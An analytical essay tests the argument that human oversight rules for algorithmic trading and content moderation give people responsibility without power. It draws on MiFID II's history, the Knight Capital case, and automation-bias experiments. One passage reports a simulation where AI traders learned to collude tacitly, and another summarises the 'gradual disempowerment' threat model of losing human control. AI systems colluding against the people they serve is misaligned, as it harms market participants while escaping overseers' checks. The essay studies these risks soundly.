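Critics of human oversight rules have mostly raised their objections separately. Some say reviewers have too little time, some that audits only check paperwork, and some that nobody controls the market as a whole. Together the objections make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Where machines act faster or in greater number than people can check, people control them only through limits, halts, samples and later review.
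2. The rules test whether such arrangements exist, not whether they change outcomes.
3. People who watch or review machines tend to defer to them.
4. The rules bind each firm singly, while loss of control can arise from many systems interacting.
5. The rules therefore give people responsibility without matching power.

### Whether slower machines would let people check more

Premise 1 fits the figures from both fields. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and nobody can approve trades at that rate. *The Gray Area* (2026), a paper on disagreement among Reddit moderators, cites Meta's report that its AI tools find about 95 percent of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram before any user reports it.

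*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long moderation labels took to appear on posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Some kinds of label appeared in large numbers within seconds, while others took hours or days. According to the study, this timing suggests that the fast labels were probably automated and that people were involved in the slow ones. Software with a long queue could also be slow, but the delays give an idea of how long human judgment takes.

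Machines can trade this fast only because the law and the exchanges allow it, and in 2012 the European Parliament tried to slow them down. Markus Ferber, who steered MiFID II through Parliament, proposed that every order stay valid for at least 500 milliseconds. Traders would not have been able to cancel or change an order during that time, according to Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT*. Mondo Visione reported that, at a committee debate that April, several members thought the rule would be hard to implement and doubted that it could change high-frequency traders' behaviour. Parliament still included it in the amendments it adopted in October.

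The rule was dropped in negotiations with the member states. The deal of January 2014 set a minimum size for price movements but no minimum time for orders to stay open, according to Treasury & Risk's *EU Lawmakers Seal Deal* (2014). Euromoney reported that some market participants had feared the rule would reduce liquidity and drive trading to other jurisdictions. The final texts instead relied on testing algorithms and halting trading, as the futures industry body FIA (2014) noted. A UK government report had also favoured circuit breakers in 2012, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

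Half a second would not have given anyone time to judge an order. Ferber's stated aim was to make "purely speculative business" with high-frequency trades unattractive, The Peninsula reported. The rule restricted only cancellations and changes, so a firm could still have sent new orders as fast as it liked. Knight's faulty orders would have traded just as quickly, and a firm using its kill function would have had to wait until its newest orders were half a second old before cancelling them. WatersTechnology's *In Regulating HFT, Europe Misses the Target* objected that resting periods would not necessarily solve the underlying problem, which it identified as feedback loops.

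Economists and exchanges have developed two other ways to slow trading. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for instance, every tenth of a second. All trades in an auction happen at the same price, so a trader gains almost nothing from being a millionth of a second faster than a rival. The other method, a speed bump, briefly delays incoming orders so that prices on the exchange can adjust before the fastest traders exploit them.

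| Proposal | Example of the delay | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum life for orders | 500 milliseconds | Parliament voted for it, but the final MiFID II left it out |
| Batch auctions | 100 milliseconds | Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until it adopted continuous trading in 2020 |
| Speed bump | 0.35 milliseconds | The US exchange IEX uses one |

The evidence suggests slower trading could make markets cheaper to use, depending on the design. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) examined message records from the London Stock Exchange. Fast traders raced each other for the same order about once a minute in each large share, and these races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Market designs that eliminated the races would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17 percent.

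Speed bumps have a less clear record. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, studied a Canadian exchange that delayed most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted some. Market makers on the exchange could withdraw their prices in time to avoid trades that would lose them money, but trading costs rose across the market.

None of these designs would let a person check orders. At ten auctions a second, an exchange would hold 234,000 auctions in each share during a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. Holding one every thirty seconds would reduce that to 780, which one person might follow for a single share but not for hundreds. Investors would also have to wait for the next auction, and those who wanted to trade sooner might go elsewhere.

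Premise 1 therefore holds for individual orders, but partly because of a political choice. Lawmakers could have slowed markets much more, but they decided against even a half-second delay. SOMO's *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading* criticised MiFID II for setting very low standards. Platforms could take a milder step by publishing a post at once but not recommending it until someone has looked at it. The premise does not cover users' complaints, which the largest platforms could apparently afford to have people read.

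### Whether the rules test for effect

Much of the evidence for premise 2 comes from reviews with positive results. Knight's staff confirmed that each control worked as intended but did not notice that one was missing. DSA auditors gave about 90 percent of platforms a positive opinion on the supervision of complaint decisions without explaining what that supervision has to achieve. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, whether or not this awareness changes any decision.

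However, the premise is too strong as a claim about the law. The Market Access Rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch for limits that existed but were too high to work. The DSA requires platforms to publish how often they reverse decisions after a complaint. ESMA wants trading firms to count how often each limit takes effect.

These tests mostly come late or leave something out. The SEC acted after at least 15 market disruptions. ESMA's briefing is not binding, and the reversal figures do not show whether a person or a program reversed the decision. A fairer version of premise 2 is that supervisors usually check before an accident whether a control exists, and find out afterwards whether it works.

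Some checks on whether oversight works could happen before an incident. RTS 6 already requires trading firms to test their emergency arrangements every year. A supervisor could ask them to plant a faulty order in a test system without warning the monitoring staff and record how long the staff take to stop it. Citigroup's trader took about 15 minutes to cancel the mistaken basket in 2022, and a drill might have shown beforehand that the monitoring desk would not react.

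Laux and Ruschemeier question whether it is enough for the AI Act to require awareness of automation bias, and suggest that the law might regulate the bias itself as a risk. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable. A provider would then have to consider whether its warning screen resembles anything that has helped people in experiments.

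### What experiments show about people who check machines

Experiments have repeatedly found that people follow bad advice from machines, but how often they do varies greatly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Some had recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had programmed to favour white or non-white candidates to different degrees.

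The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose candidates from both groups at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. They resisted severe bias only slightly more than moderate bias. But the candidates were about equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean rejecting a clearly better one. Participants might have resisted more if the résumés had contradicted the recommendations.

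*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment with professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

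About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic system tended to choose against women and against Italians. The warning did not prevent this, which is a discouraging result given the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

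Yet these professionals did not defer much to the system. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine algorithm aversion, and write that they did not observe automation bias. Their result contradicts premise 3 as worded, but it still helps the argument because the system's discrimination influenced the participants even though they ignored much of its advice.

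Training may reduce deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of similar age and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

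In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These rates include trials in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Failure to follow correct advice was much more common, at about 45 percent of trials in both groups, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets had more training, but they took part three years later than the public, so training may not explain the whole difference.

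Training did not protect doctors in a smaller trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It gave 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI six fictitious cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. Those offered sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. Only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors may have lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the difference between these averages.

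*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial with 72 physicians. Half of them saw a colour-coded accuracy rating next to each piece of advice and a note on how accurate ChatGPT generally was. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so these physicians were relying on AI to decide when to doubt the advice.

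Expertise and effort also affect how often people correct the software. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks like their real ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, people accepted harmful AI advice about 7 percent of the time, although AI improved their performance overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. A platform should expect more approvals if moderators can approve the software's decision with one click but must write an explanation before rejecting it.

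All these experiments concern people who receive advice, so they apply better to moderators than to traders. Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings, which is the opposite of deferring. Knight's staff had no recommendation to follow and were watching a screen that sent no alerts. Failing to act because a machine has raised no alarm is a different form of automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues could not test.

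In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies, drew on earlier experiments, and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and software suppliers avoid accountability. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the system.

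Green's criticism applies most directly to Article 14 of the AI Act and to complaint reviewers under the DSA. In 2025 he made a similar point about platforms, where reviewers often have many cases and little time (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). It applies less to trading, where hard limits work even if nobody is paying attention. The recent experiments suggest that he was too pessimistic about some settings, since training and better displays appear to help. But they also support his demand for evidence in advance, because people's performance varied so much between tasks that a regulator can't assume oversight will work.

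### Loss of control through many systems at once

Suppose 40 firms each run an algorithm that sells up to $100 million of shares when prices fall by 2 percent. Every firm has tested its algorithm, and a sale of that size is within its limits. If one large sale pushes prices down by 2 percent, the 40 algorithms may together sell $4 billion, about as much as the order that preceded the Flash Crash of 2010. Each chief executive could still truthfully certify that the firm's controls had worked.

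Regulators saw something similar in the Flash Crash, when high-frequency firms passed the same futures contracts back and forth and many others withdrew at once. Smaller events are harder to interpret. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds, and attributed them to crowds of competing algorithms. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, mainly blamed market rules and a type of order that trades aggressively on one exchange regardless of prices elsewhere. If they are right, many of these crashes began with a single firm's order, which that firm's own limits could have stopped.

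Algorithms can also interact without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several AI traders learned by trial and error. The traders learned to bid less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition, although they never communicated and nobody instructed them to cooperate. Prices became less informative as a result. Real markets have many more participants than the simulation. But if the same thing happened in practice, a compliance officer would find nothing wrong with any one algorithm, since each would have kept within its limits and made a profit.

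*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues much more broadly that people can lose control without any single failure. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose the influence this gave them, as well as formal controls such as voting, even if no AI system tries to take power. Each company may be acting sensibly when it replaces workers, even though nobody chose the combined effect.

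The reasoning applies in a small way to content moderation. TikTok's moderators in Berlin could go on strike in 2025 because the company still needed some of their work. A platform that moderates entirely by software has no staff who can refuse to enforce a policy, and no oversight rule replaces that check. Markets are a weaker example because exchanges can halt trading, prices usually recover quickly after flash crashes, and people still own the firms and decide whether to keep trading.

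Premise 4 also leaves out rules that apply to more than one firm. Circuit breakers stop everyone's trading in a share, and US price bands apply across exchanges. MiFID II requires trading venues to ensure that their systems can cope with surges of orders, a duty the European Parliament wanted in addition to those on trading firms. Euromoney reported that venues must also limit how many unexecuted orders a member sends for each completed trade, and that firms must label their orders so that supervisors can trace each order to an algorithm. After a crash, a supervisor can use these labels to reconstruct how the algorithms affected each other.

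This leaves a narrower gap in human oversight of the whole market during trading. Market-wide rules mostly halt trading automatically or help supervisors explain a crash later. People oversee live trading inside each firm, where they can see their own orders but not their competitors'. An exchange sees every order on its own market but doesn't know the strategies behind them.

### Who is responsible, and who lacks power

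The conclusion refers to "people" as if they were one group, but the rules give different people different amounts of responsibility and power. After the trading accidents, regulators fined Knight Capital, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. All three had the power to set lower limits, so responsibility and power matched fairly well. Regulators did not fine the engineers at Knight or the monitoring staff at Citigroup, who had little power in practice. Moderators do not pay the fines for breaches of the DSA either.

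The chief executive's certificate under the Market Access Rule comes closest to the conclusion, although Knight's chief executive lacked information rather than power.

Green's criticism suggests a more accurate conclusion, which is that a firm can point to a moderator or a trader as proof of human control even if that person rarely changes anything. This does harm because regulators and the public feel safer than they should, and the firm has less reason to fix the software. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 and holds even if no one is unfairly blamed, though frontline workers may still suffer for mistakes in ways that don't appear in records of fines, such as losing their jobs.

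If 40 firms' systems interact to cause a crash and each firm has complied with the rules, no firm is responsible for it. Premise 4 therefore describes a lack of both responsibility and power, so it does little to support a conclusion about people who have responsibility without power.

### Authority moved to a higher level

Defenders of the rules can reply that people never needed to check every trade or post. Their authority shifted from making single decisions to setting limits and answering for them. People setting a limit can take weeks, study thousands of past orders and consult colleagues, which a trader cannot do during a crash. Their decision then applies to every later order. When Merrill Lynch cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, it constrained its traders and algorithms more than anyone watching a screen could have.

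People who hold this view accept premise 1. They can also accept premise 3, since people's tendency to defer is a good reason not to depend on them at the last moment. They deny premise 2 for limits, because a limit that rejects an order changes the outcome. Citigroup's hard blocks, for example, rejected more than half of the mistaken basket by value. Holders of this view also deny the conclusion, because the managers responsible for the limits have the power to change them.

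Interviews in the Joint Research Centre's study support this account. Human resources and banking professionals saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Whoever writes the guidelines therefore has more authority over discrimination than the person reviewing each applicant. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote the orders are responsible for the resulting mistakes.

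However, the people at the higher level have a mixed record. Managers at Merrill and Citigroup had the authority to tighten their limits earlier but did so only after the accidents. Low limits can lose a firm business, and the rules let each firm set its own. On platforms, authority has also moved further from the people affected, since a user's complaint cannot change the policy behind a decision.

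Moving authority up within a firm does not answer premise 4 either, because answering it would require authority over the whole market. In the United States, the SEC and the exchanges have that authority over price bands, but nobody has comparable authority over how different firms' strategies combine.

### Order and fair procedure as the aim

Human control may also be the wrong measure. On this view, the trading rules exist to keep markets orderly and the DSA's complaint rules exist to treat users fairly, so a regulator should judge the first by how prices behave and the second by how complaints are handled. A hard block that stops a mistyped order has succeeded even if nobody knew about the mistake.

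The history of MiFID II supports this reading. Parliament wanted measures to ensure that high-frequency trading "does not create a disorderly market and cannot be used for abusive purposes", according to the European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments. Recast* (2012). The summary lists risk controls on all orders and a way to hold traders accountable, but no requirement that people approve what algorithms do. Even the half-second rule was meant to discourage speculation. Corrêa and colleagues likewise treat human oversight in the AI Act as a means to fairness, for example by correcting biased results to protect people's right to non-discrimination.

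Someone who takes this view can accept premises 1 and 3 as facts about machines and people. They would say premise 2 uses the wrong test, because an arrangement should be judged by whether it prevents disorder or unfairness, whoever or whatever makes the decision. They would reject the conclusion for the same reason, adding that the rules never guaranteed people power to match their responsibility. By their test, the evidence is fairly good for the US price bands, which appear to have reduced extreme short-lived volatility, and for complaints, where platforms reversed 17.7 million decisions in half a year.

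But premise 4 is also a problem for this view. If algorithms that comply with every rule can together cause a crash, the market is disorderly whether or not anyone cares about human control. SOMO cites a report by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which found that high-frequency trading can amplify volatility in turbulent times.

The view also fits some laws better than others. It is convincing for circuit breakers and for most of the Market Access Rule, whose limits work automatically. It is less convincing for RTS 6, which requires compliance staff with enough authority to challenge traders, and it does not fit Article 14 of the AI Act, which makes human oversight a requirement in its own right. Article 20 of the DSA is the clearest exception, because a platform that left every complaint to software would break the law even if the software treated users fairly, deciding each complaint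 correctly and explaining each decision well.
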